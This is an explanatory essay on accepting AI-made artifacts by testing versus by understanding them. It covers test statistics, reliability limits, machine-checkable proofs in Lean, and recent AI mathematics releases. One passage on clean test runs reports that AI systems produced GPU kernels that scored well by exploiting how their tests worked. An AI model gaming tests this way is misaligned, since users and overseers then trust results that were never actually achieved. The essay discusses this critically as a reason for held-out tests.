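# Testing AI-generated artifacts versus understanding them

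## Two grounds for accepting something an AI has made

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now produce artifacts for people to use, such as programs, proofs, circuit designs, trained models and research results. Somebody has to decide whether to rely on each artifact, and there are two main grounds for doing so. People can test it and find that it does what it should, or they can work out how it does it. Engineers relied on both long before AI, usually together. At least one person has normally understood a human-written program at some point, but there may be nobody who has understood a program written by an AI. The people who receive it then have to choose how much effort to put into understanding it.

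Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a function that puts a list of whole numbers into ascending order, and the AI returns twenty lines of code. Before she can judge the code, she needs a specification, which is a statement of what the artifact must do and must never do. For sorting, no item in the output may be smaller than the item before it, and the output must contain exactly the items of the input, each as many times as it occurred there. The second requirement is easy to forget, but without it, a function that always returns an empty list would meet the specification.

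She runs the function on 10,000 random lists of up to a hundred numbers. Every list comes out right, so she starts using it. This is test-based acceptance, because she accepts the artifact on the grounds that its observed behaviour met the specification on the inputs she tried.

Later she reads the code. The function goes through the list from left to right, sliding each item leftward past every larger item and stopping when it meets one that is no larger. If the items on the left were in order before a step, they are still in order after it, and there is one more of them. A single item is always in order, so the whole list is in order when the function reaches the end. No items are lost, because each step only moves them. She now has grounds for understanding-based acceptance, meaning that someone can explain why the artifact works and predict what it does on inputs that nobody has tried.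 Her explanation covers lists of every length. It also shows that the function is very slow on long lists that start in reverse order, a problem that her specification didn't cover and her tests on ten thousand short lists didn't reveal. Every item in such a list has to slide past all the items before it, so a reversed list of a million numbers takes about 500 billion moves.

Reading a program can also leave errors undetected. The reader may explain the method she expected to find and overlook a mistake in one line that a single run would have exposed. In 1977 the computer scientist Donald Knuth warned readers of his code that he had "only proved it correct, not tried it", a remark the University of Washington (2014) quotes in a software testing course.

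Proofs and certificates fall between the two grounds. The programmer could write her explanation as a formal proof, in which every step follows from earlier steps by a fixed rule, and have a program check the steps. The conclusion then holds for every list, but a colleague who trusts the checker can rely on it without understanding how sorting works. A certificate is evidence delivered with a single result that lets a simple checker confirm that result completely. The sorting function could return each item's original position along with the sorted list. A few lines of code could then confirm that no position occurs twice, that each item matches the one at its original position, and that the order is right, regardless of how the function produced the list.

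Edsger Dijkstra already saw in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that proof and insight are different things. He used mathematical induction to prove that a two-line loop correctly finds the first value in a sequence with a given property. As in the sorting explanation, the proof shows that a statement holds at the start and that each pass through the loop preserves it. The argument takes about a page, and he admitted that its "pomp and length" infuriated him, since any experienced programmer can see at a glance that the loop is right. Dijkstra thought that such a programmer was unconsciously relying on a theorem he had once convinced himself of but whose proof he had since forgotten.

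A proof also establishes less than the word "correct" suggests. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* argues that a proof shows only that code conforms to a specification, which may itself be wrong. The essay's author wrote a short function that finds the item before a given item in a list, along with a formal specification of it. The proving software rejected the code, but the fault was in the specification, which was wrong for certain lists with repeated items. He noticed this only while checking the finished essay. The essay also defends testing on practical grounds, because even a little testing may find a real fault, while a half-finished proof provides almost no benefit.

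### Testing from the outside

The programmer's test on 10,000 lists was black-box testing, which checks a program's outputs for given inputs without examining how the program works. Every such test needs a test oracle, which is whatever determines whether an output is correct, such as a stored answer, a rule or a trusted second program. The rule for sorting is unusually easy to apply, because one pass through the output shows whether it is in order, and comparing the count of each item with the input shows whether the items are the same. A program that forecasts next year's sales has no comparable rule, so the tester has to wait a year to check its output.

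A tester who has a second program for the same task can use differential testing, which means running both programs on the same input and treating any disagreement as a fault in one of them. A sorting function, for example, can be compared with the sort that comes with the programming language. The method needs no stored answers, but it misses every fault that the two programs share, and separately written programs share more faults than one might expect. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of one program and ran them on a million inputs. On average a version failed on 7 inputs in 10,000. Versions failed together often enough for Knight and Leveson to reject, at the 99 per cent confidence level, the assumption that they failed independently.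 One reason, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), is that some inputs are harder than others, so one program's failure on an input makes it more likely that another will fail there too. Two programs from the same AI model are unlikely to fail more independently than programs from separate human teams.

Fuzzing means testing with very many machine-generated inputs. It takes little effort and reaches odd combinations that no human tester would think of, but it can miss any particular one. For example, the sorting function might handle every value correctly except the smallest number that fits into 32 bits. That number would be a trigger, an input or condition, rare in ordinary use, that makes the artifact behave differently. Only about one in 43 million random lists of a hundred 32-bit numbers would contain it, so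 a test with ten million lists would probably miss it. People who write fuzzing tools therefore deliberately mix in extreme values, which helps find triggers that somebody can guess.

Dijkstra also gave the classic statement of the difficulty. His university had installed a computer with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers, and he asked how anyone could know that the circuit was right. There are 2^54 possible multiplications, or about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would take more than 10,000 years. The circuit will therefore perform almost none of them in its working life, but its users need every one to be right because they cannot know in advance which ones they will ask for. A tester who treats the circuit as a black box can only try a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra concluded that the only hope lay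 in "taking the structure of the mechanism into account", and added the now-famous corollary that testing can be used to show that bugs are present, "but never to show their absence".

Taken literally, the corollary is false, as Dijkstra's own arithmetic implies. A circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has only 65,536 possible inputs, and at the speed of Dijkstra's machine a tester could try them all in a few seconds. Testing every input does show the absence of bugs, provided that the output depends only on those inputs. If the circuit also responds to temperature, or a program reads the clock or keeps data from earlier calls, the true input space is far larger than the list the tester tried.

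*Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* adds a subtler exception, in which a tester divides the inputs into classes, proves that the artifact treats all members of a class alike, and then tests one member of each. For example, if sorting code only compares and moves numbers, it handles 30, 10, 20 exactly as it handles 3, 1, 2. Ten numbers can form about 102 million different patterns of greater, smaller and equal, so testing one list for each pattern is enough to check every possible list of ten. But this works only if somebody has first read the code to make sure that it does nothing else with the numbers.

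### What a clean run of tests proves

Most artifacts have too many possible inputs for any of this, and the tester is left with a sample. A clean sample still carries information, and a short calculation gives the amount. Let p be the probability that the artifact fails on one input of the kind it will meet in use. It passes a single test with probability 1 − p, and it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. The useful question is how large p could be before a clean run becomes an implausible stroke of luck. If "implausible" means a chance of 5 per cent, the limit lies where

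(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms on both sides gives

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and therefore

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after n tests without a failure, 3/n is an upper bound on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 is replaced by about 4.6. Doctors also use the rule. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a 1995 note in the *British Medical Journal*, addressed surgeons who were reporting series of operations without a death. Under the rule, 300 such operations are compatible with a true death rate of up to 1 in 100.

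If the sorting function sorts 10,000 test lists without error, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a service that sorts a million lists a day would return 300 wrong ones daily. To lower the bound to one failure in a million, the programmer needs about 3 million error-free tests, which a computer can run in minutes. Testing becomes impractical for a machine that must run continuously and fail no more than once in a billion hours, because it would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies in parallel would cut this to about 340 years.

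The bound depends on two assumptions, and both are easy to break without noticing. One is that the tests resemble real use, with each input appearing among the tests about as often as it will in practice. The programmer tried lists of up to a hundred numbers. If her users sort lists of a million, the figure of 3 in 10,000 does not apply to them. Littlewood and Strigini say that a program has no reliability of its own, only a reliability in a particular environment, and that the same operating system can be dependable at one site and troublesome at another. The tests must also be independent, because three million slight variations on the same list amount to far fewer than three million tests.

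The other assumption is that the artifact has not been shaped to fit the tests. A function that merely stores the right answers to 10,000 known lists passes all 10,000, and its failure rate on fresh lists may be 100 per cent. There are many cases between that extreme and a real solution, and AI systems have produced GPU kernels (small programs for graphics processors) that scored well by exploiting the way their tests worked. The usual precaution is a held-out test, which the maker of the artifact could not see while making it. Ordinary repair work also weakens the bound. When an AI runs the tests, changes the code and runs them again until nothing fails, the last run is clean partly because the AI kept making changes until it was. Littlewood and Strigini note that a human programmer's fix may likewise introduce a new fault of any size, and that testing can give confidence in the fix only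 if the program then runs for a long time without a failure. On a strict reading, the count n starts again from zero after every change.

The bound also depends on the oracle, since it covers only the failures that the oracle catches. In medical research, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* makes the same point by asking, of any trial that reports no harm, how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

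### Software that must almost never fail

Civil aviation sets a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours for critical systems in transport aircraft. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, there is about a one in ten chance that a single critical system, out of many on board, will cause such a failure at least once over the thirty-year life of a fleet of 1,000 aircraft. The aviation rule excluded software faults from this limit, which they found unreasonable wherever engineers state the other risks in numbers.

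Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, asked whether any practical amount of testing could demonstrate reliability of this order. They took a slightly harder target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight, or one failure in about 10 billion hours. Testing a single copy would take 1.14 million years, on average, to produce the first failure. Testing ten copies, about the most anyone can afford of such systems, would take 114,000 years.

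Testers can lower a program's failure rate by removing the faults they find, but reaching a low enough rate this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from published data on six programs. In one of them, the chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. Even on the generous assumption that this trend would continue steadily, testers would have to remove 23 faults in all, and finding the twenty-third would take about 340,000 years of running time. Littlewood and Strigini explain that returns diminish so sharply because testers find the faults that cause frequent failures early, leaving those that rarely cause one. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution.

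This conclusion does not apply to one class of artifacts, whose limits Butler and Finelli worked out. Whether an artifact belongs to this class depends on how many inputs it must handle during its mission. If the inputs arrive slowly and each test takes only a tenth of a second, testers can compress years of use into days. For the target of one in a billion over ten hours, the expected time to find a failure falls as follows.

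| Inputs in real use | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per second | 114,000 years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

Flight control is in the top row because it takes in at least ten readings a second. Butler and Finelli considered the lower rows mostly theoretical, because slow systems tend to do more work on each input and so take longer to test.

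Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same result with a different argument, which shows more clearly where understanding comes in. They asked what a rational observer should believe after watching a program run for t hours without failing. An observer who starts with no opinion should give even odds that it will run for another t hours, so even odds on a billion hours require a billion hours without failure. To get better odds from a feasible test, the observer must already have confidence in the program. In one of their examples, a tester has 1,000 hours and wants even odds on a million, which she can reach only if she believed before the test that the program would run for close to a million hours.

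A development method's good record is only weak support for trusting what it produces next. If the method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 11 in 12 after ten successes. The same limit applies when someone trusts an AI's code because its earlier code worked. Proofs give stronger support, but Littlewood and Strigini observed that a proof may contain errors and that it applies to a formal description of the product and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. They had more hope for simple designs, small changes to products that have already worked well, and systems in which nobody's life depends on a single program. British guidelines for nuclear power took this last approach. Safety analysts were not to assume that critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so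 the plant also needed separate protection.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back after two decades and found the basic message still valid, even though computers had become vastly faster since 1993. Cheap computing let engineers simulate far more testing, but the doubt had shifted to whether the simulated surroundings and the test oracle were trustworthy. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it. This seems right, and it means testing may be enough for an AI-made artifact whose use is slow, narrow and easy to check.

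### Degrees of understanding

If testing can provide no more confidence, the rest has to come from knowing how the artifact works, and people can know that to very different degrees. Knowing the design is the least demanding degree, and the programmer reaches it once she recognises that her sorting function works by sliding each item into place. Knowing every part takes more, because she must be able to say what each line does and why it is there. Neither guarantees that she can predict how the function will behave in new conditions, as she did when she foresaw the trouble with a long reversed list. These degrees of knowledge are nearly the same for a function of twenty lines, but they differ more in larger artifacts.

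In *Intellectual Debt*, Harvard professor Jonathan Zittrain describes a system whose behaviour its own designers cannot fully predict. Engineers at Google built Inception, a neural network that recognises what is in a photograph. They know its full architecture, but Zittrain says even they do not know how it gets a given image right. Students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology altered the pixels of a cat photograph in a way no human viewer would notice, and the network identified the cat as guacamole with complete confidence. Knowing the architecture had given nobody a reason to expect that particular mistake.

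In another of his stories, parts that anyone can understand combined to produce a result nobody expected. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen learned that the cheapest copy of an unremarkable book about flies was listed on Amazon for about $1.7 million. Two sellers were setting their prices by formula. One charged 99.83 per cent of the other's price, to be slightly cheaper, while the other charged 127.059 per cent of the first seller's, presumably because he did not own the book and would have had to buy it. Each rule is easy to understand by itself, but together they raised both prices by about 27 per cent with every round.

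Size makes this worse. Dijkstra held that two things that differ in scale by a factor of a hundred are no longer comparable. He gave a rough formula in which a program of N components, each correct with probability p, is correct with probability p^N. If a program has a thousand components and each is 99.9 per cent likely to be correct, the whole program has only about a 37 per cent chance of being correct. He therefore demanded that programmers build things in a form that people can reason about. Johnson and Butler make a similar demand of life-critical systems in *Design for Validation*. They expect formal proof to be manageable only if the designers had it in mind from the start. An AI that works towards passing tests has no particular reason to build that way unless someone asks it to.

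The degree of understanding that matters most for accepting an artifact is the ability to predict what it will do. Someone who claims to understand the artifact can check this ability by writing down what they expect it to do on inputs nobody has tried, and then running it. Repeated checks tend to expose explanations that merely sound right.

### Intellectual debt

People often go ahead without such understanding. *Intellectual Debt* (Zittrain, 2019) names the result after technical debt, the trouble that builds up when programmers patch a system hastily and put off the proper repair. Intellectual debt builds up when people use what works without knowing why it works. Zittrain's example is aspirin, which chemists discovered in 1897, though an explanation of how it works came only in 1995. He argued that machine learning extends this practice from drug discovery to almost every field.

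Zittrain does not think the debt is always a mistake. He writes that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown, and that a machine-made pizza recipe needs no theory. He worries about what happens as the debt accumulates. It is hard to predict how a system will handle unusual situations, including those an attacker has prepared, without knowing how it works. Unexplained systems also begin to use one another's output, as the two booksellers' formulas did, and then the debt belongs to nobody in particular. He also fears that research will shift towards producing answers, leaving fewer people to work on explanations. He thinks people who have only answers miss the warning they would get from seeing a theory stop fitting the facts.

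Some of the debt may be permanent. Zittrain cites the philosopher David Weinberger's suggestion that parts of nature may be predictable with enough computing power but have no simple theory behind them. If so, requiring an explanation before accepting any result would mean giving up some useful results for good. Zittrain makes the more modest proposal that society keep a balance sheet of where it relies on answers nobody can explain, so that researchers know which to work on first. This applies to programs as well as drugs.

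## Algorithms and proofs that a machine can check completely

Intellectual debt does less harm when a check can cover every possible input. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that its system AlphaEvolve had found a new way to multiply two 4×4 matrices. No person devised the method, but anyone with a computer can quickly confirm that it is correct for all such matrices.

### A multiplication method found by search

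A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The product of two 2×2 matrices A and B is another 2×2 matrix, and each of its entries combines a row of A with a column of B. For example, the entry in row 1 and column 2 is

c12 = a11·b12 + a12·b22

where a12 stands for the number in row 1 and column 2 of A. The four entries take eight multiplications in all. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a method that takes seven, at the price of some extra additions. The method also works when each entry is itself a matrix, so a programmer can cut two large matrices into blocks, multiply the blocks by Strassen's method, and use it again inside every block. Two rounds of this multiply 4×4 matrices with 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications, where the ordinary method takes 64.

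AlphaEvolve's method for multiplying 4×4 matrices takes 48 multiplications instead of 49. The system uses language models to propose changes to a program, runs each changed program, scores the result and builds on the best ones. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), the programs in this case were search procedures that looked for multiplication methods. Over 54 sizes of matrix, they matched the best known method in 38 cases, improved on it in 14 and fell short in two. The gain for 4×4 matrices is modest. Matrices with about a million rows allow ten levels of 4×4 blocks, and the new method would save about 19 per cent of the multiplications.

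All methods of this kind have the same form. They add up entries of A with fixed coefficients, do the same with entries of B, multiply the two sums, and combine several such products into each entry of the answer. Two of Strassen's seven products are

M3 = a11·(b12 − b22)

M5 = (a11 + a12)·b22

and he obtains c12 by adding them. Multiplying out the brackets gives

M3 + M5 = a11·b12 − a11·b22 + a11·b22 + a12·b22

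The two middle terms cancel, leaving the definition of c12. Pairing each of the four entries of A with each of the four entries of B gives 16 pairs. To confirm c12, a checker has to verify that two of these pairs have coefficient 1 and the other fourteen have coefficient 0, which makes 16 equations. The product has four entries, so checking Strassen's whole method requires 64 equations. For 4×4 matrices, there are 256 pairs and the product has 16 entries, so there are 4,096 equations.

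These equations contain only the method's fixed coefficients. If they all hold, the method is algebraically equivalent to the definition of matrix multiplication, so it gives the correct product for every pair of matrices. Dijkstra's tester could not establish this for every input to the multiplying circuit, because she could only try inputs one at a time. Someone had to understand matrix multiplication well enough to see that the 4,096 equations are sufficient, but that knowledge is about the problem and applies to any method that AlphaEvolve or anyone else proposes.

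AlphaEvolve's results are less reliable when the score covers only some of the cases. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem with a separate case for each whole number n. The researchers asked for a construction that works for every n but scored the programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found the best solution for all perfect squares, sometimes without identifying the principle behind it. One such program was optimal for only some of the other values of n.

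A search can also use approximate arithmetic if the final check is exact. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026) sought a lower upper bound on omega, the exponent that describes how the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices grows with their size. The programs that AlphaEvolve modified ran for about five hours each on one graphics processor, using ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds. The researchers then converted the best solution to fractions and recomputed everything exactly, replacing each logarithm with a fraction slightly above or below it, chosen so that the substitution could not make the bound too low. They were still preparing to release the solution and the checking code when they published, so outsiders could not repeat the check.

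### Novelty, usefulness and rounding

Checking the 4,096 equations settled whether AlphaEvolve's method was correct, but people still argued about whether it was new. DeepMind had called it the first improvement on Strassen's method in this setting for 56 years. Critics pointed out that Shmuel Winograd's 1968 method also needs 48 multiplications, and that Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46. Both methods rely on a·b being equal to b·a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. They therefore can't be applied to the blocks of a larger matrix, and a method for small matrices is valuable for large ones because it can be applied this way. DeepMind's own earlier system, AlphaTensor, had reached 47 in 2022, but only for an arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. The claim to a record therefore holds if "in this setting" excludes methods that require a·b = b·a and methods that work only where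 1 + 1 = 0.

AlphaEvolve's coefficients were also complex numbers, which include the square root of −1. Multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three ordinary multiplications, so the method saved nothing for matrices of ordinary numbers. Within weeks, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* (2025) removed this restriction. Mathematicians already understood that certain symmetries turn one correct multiplication method into another. Applying one of these symmetries to AlphaEvolve's method made it more useful by producing a version whose coefficients are all fractions.

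The equations also assume exact arithmetic, so two methods can satisfy all 4,096 of them and still accumulate different rounding errors on a computer. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents another version that reduces these errors and still uses 48 multiplications.

### Checking a single answer

Someone who needs only one product can ignore how it was computed. Suppose a customer sends two matrices A and B to a computing service and receives a matrix C, which the service claims is AB. If the matrices have 10,000 rows and columns, computing the product again in the ordinary way takes a trillion multiplications. In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a much faster check. The customer picks a column r of random zeros and ones, computes Br, A(Br) and Cr, and compares the last two. Each of these three products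 multiplies a matrix by a single column, so the check takes about 300 million multiplications.

For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the service returns a matrix C with 51 in place of 50. If the customer picks r = (1, 1), one of four possible choices, then Br is (11, 15) and A(Br) is (41, 93), while Cr is (41, 94). The difference exposes the error.

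| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | error missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | error missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | error caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | error caught |

A wrong C passes a round with probability at most 1/2, whatever its size and however many errors it contains. In the row of any wrong entry, A(Br) and Cr differ by the sum of the errors in the columns where r has a 1. If the other digits of r are fixed, switching the digit for the wrong entry's column from 0 to 1 changes this sum by that entry's error, so the sum cannot be zero both times. At least one of the two digits therefore exposes the error, and the customer picks each with probability 1/2. After 20 rounds, each with a fresh random column, a wrong matrix has less than one chance in a million of passing them all.

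The service cannot prepare for this check, because the customer picks r after receiving C. If the service knew in advance that r would be (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column of C. Freivalds' bound makes no assumption about the errors, because all the randomness comes from the customer's coin tosses, whereas the rule of three gives a bound only if the tests resemble real use. Freivalds' bound applies only to this one product, so the customer has to run the check again for the next one.

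Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a general theory of such checks in 1989. Their program checker receives a program and one input, and it may run the program on other inputs. With high probability, it must approve the answer if the program is right on all inputs and report a fault if the program is wrong on the given input. The checker must also run faster than the program, so that it cannot simply solve the problem again.

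One of their examples concerns two networks, G and H, which may be the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose a program reports that they are different. The checker tosses a coin to choose G or H, makes a copy of the chosen network with its names shuffled, and runs the program on G and the copy. If the networks really are different, a correct program reports a match exactly when the coin chose G. If they are the same, nothing in the copy reveals which one the coin chose, so the program's answer fits the coin only half the time. After twenty rounds, a wrong answer again has less than one chance in a million of passing. Many tasks have no known checker of this kind, and whether checking is easier than producing in general is a question for AI safety research.

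A certificate can make the checker's work even simpler. Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who wrote LEDA, a library of network programs, began using certificates after one of their programs wrongly classified a network as impossible to draw without crossing lines. When the later version gives that answer, it also marks a part of the network that has one of two patterns known to force a crossing. A user can confirm the pattern without knowing how the program found it.

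### Proofs in Lean

Formal proofs extend this approach to statements that cover infinitely many cases. Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical definitions, theorems and proofs. A small trusted program called the kernel checks every step and rejects invalid ones, whether the author is a careless student or an AI that nobody understands. The recipient only has to check that the proof adds no unproved assumptions and does not contain the word "sorry", which Lean users write to mark a gap they intend to fill later.

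Writing such a proof can take far more work than writing the argument for human readers. Epoch AI, a research organisation, gives the example of an OpenAI model's resolution of a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős about equal distances between points. The written proof had 18 pages, and the Lean version had 1.2 million lines. The Lean version was so long mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that the paper could cite but nobody had yet added to Lean's standard library.

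AI systems now do much of this work. In August 2026 OpenAI released *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. A model found the arguments, helped people write them up, and then formalised them all in Lean. The company's October release was far larger but was checked much less completely.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, they came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI sorted them into 372 families of related results. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) cites OpenAI's estimate that about 42 per cent of the main results have Lean formalisations. This figure does not give the number of checked manuscripts, because one family may contain a main result,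 its consequences and alternative proofs.

OpenAI warned that some of the unformalised results might contain errors, and it withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two used the same construction. Lean's kernel would have rejected the false step. OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected claims, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Reports differ on who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits an internal audit at OpenAI, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits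 outside experts.

Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects errors, possibly serious ones, in the proofs without a Lean check. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts close to his field of number theory and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the checked manuscripts first.

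Without a formal proof, someone has to read the argument, and readers miss mistakes. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) presents OSVerify, an AI tool that searches mathematical papers for mistakes. It found a substantial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints, and the company's internal models had missed them all. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) adds that experts confirmed the mistakes and that the main conclusions still held after revision. Much of this evidence comes from the tool's own developers. A review that finds no mistakes may say little about whether a proof is correct. In another case from the notes, an AI repaired a faulty proof and three further AI reviews found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof.

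In late October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that the company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it. Until the proof is published, outside mathematicians can neither check it nor use it to understand why the result holds.

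### Proving the wrong statement

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses what mathematicians meant. Another question from Erdős illustrates the problem. He asked whether, for a set of whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 7, every sufficiently large number is a sum of distinct powers of each. If one subtracts 1 from each number in the set and adds up the reciprocals, the total must be at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, it is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1.

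FormalConjectures, a public collection of open problems in Lean, contained a version of this question. In November 2025 Boris Alexeev gave it to Aristotle, a proof-writing AI from the company Harmonic, and received a valid proof within hours. He then noticed that the Lean statement required a total equal to 1, although the comment beside it had "at least 1", so the proof covered only some of the intended cases. Aristotle also proved the corrected statement, but that statement still allowed the number 1, the zeroth power of every number, which makes the problem much easier. Erdős had published this easier version, but in an earlier paper with three co-authors he had posed the harder one, in which the powers start at 3, 4 and 7. Aristotle had not solved that version. Lean had checked every step correctly, but only people who knew the problem's history could tell which version Aristotle had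 proved.

Such mistakes are common even among specialists. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal that specialists wrote in Lean by hand and reviewed. A later search with AI systems found errors in 11 of these statements. In another seven cases, the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same source reports that FormalConjectures had 3,604 statements in early October 2026 and had accepted 511 corrections to misstated ones. However, people have much less to check than the kernel does. *Studying proof data with proof theory* cites work by Kallel and El Louadi on another AI release, in which the statements a person must audit made up a small fraction of the whole proof.

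A correct theorem may also come with a written proof that differs from the one the kernel checked. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. They wanted to show that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1, and they deliberately used the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, although p(0) is 1. They asked an OpenAI model to write this argument in Lean. The model produced a valid proof with the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The theorem was true and the Lean proof was right, but the argument that it was supposed to confirm was wrong.

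In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. Quanta Magazine reported that the Lean check had given mathematicians confidence in the result. But Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found differences. In one estimate, the paper controls a function using four additional derivatives of another function, while the corresponding Lean theorem is weaker because it uses five. They do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI accepts that its models may have produced two different proofs. The differences matter most to readers who want to reuse a step from the paper, because the Lean check may not cover that step.

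Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can guarantee a faithful translation of every mathematical text. This is a worst-case result, so a patient expert can still compare one paper with its Lean code, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

### The four-colour dispute

Long before AI wrote any proofs, mathematicians argued about proofs that nobody could follow. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 configurations. A computer then worked for more than a thousand hours to show that none of these configurations could occur in such a map, a calculation that no person could repeat by hand.

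The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that the computer proof of the four-colour theorem had changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Until then, he wrote, a mathematician could survey a proof from beginning to end and be convinced by it. Anyone who accepts the four-colour theorem also has to believe that a machine worked properly, a belief based on experience, like those of physics. He imagined Martian mathematicians among whom a genius called Simon proves many theorems in the normal way, then begins to justify new ones with the words "Simon says". The Martians accept these too, because Simon has always been right. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer was much the same.

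Critics replied that surveying is only a way of checking a proof, and that a proof need not be easy to check. We also trust long calculations on paper because experience shows that careful people rarely make the same slip twice. I find no reason in this exchange to treat machines and people differently in principle, but Tymoczko was right that trust in a computation needs evidence. There was little such evidence for Appel and Haken's proof at first. When Neil Robertson and three colleagues tried to verify it in the 1990s, they gave up and devised a simpler proof, which still needed a computer.

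In 2005 Georges Gonthier, a researcher at Microsoft, completed a formal proof of the four colour theorem in Coq, a system similar to Lean, covering both the computer's part of the argument and the part people had written by hand. A sceptic now has to trust Coq's small kernel, which many people have used and examined, instead of a program written for this one theorem. She also has to read the definitions that state the theorem. This addresses the problem in the Simon story well, because Gonthier's readers can run the check themselves, whereas Simon's listeners had only his record to rely on. Running the check still does not explain why four colours are enough.

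In his essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), the American mathematician William Thurston wrote that the controversy reflected a wish for human understanding in addition to the knowledge that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He regarded such understanding as the real product of mathematics. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers, but he did little to explain the thinking behind them. Other mathematicians soon left the field, partly because they expected him to solve its remaining problems. He later put more effort into building up ideas that others could use.

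OpenAI's manuscripts raise the same problem on a larger scale. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems among those solved but could not make sense of the paper. With a Lean proof, he would know that the answer is right but still have nothing to build on. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, has begun to extract ideas from the release. He collected lemmas, constructions and methods of proof that others might reuse from 38 of the 372 families, and left their validity and novelty for later study. This reading is slow, and it happens after the theorems are public.

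### Verified software

Programmers can apply the same methods to software by writing a formal specification and proving that the code meets it. The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which a team in Sydney finished verifying in 2009. It has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took about 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects before the proof was complete, and the verification found another 144. This is strong evidence that proof can find faults that tests miss, although the tests may not have been as thorough as possible.

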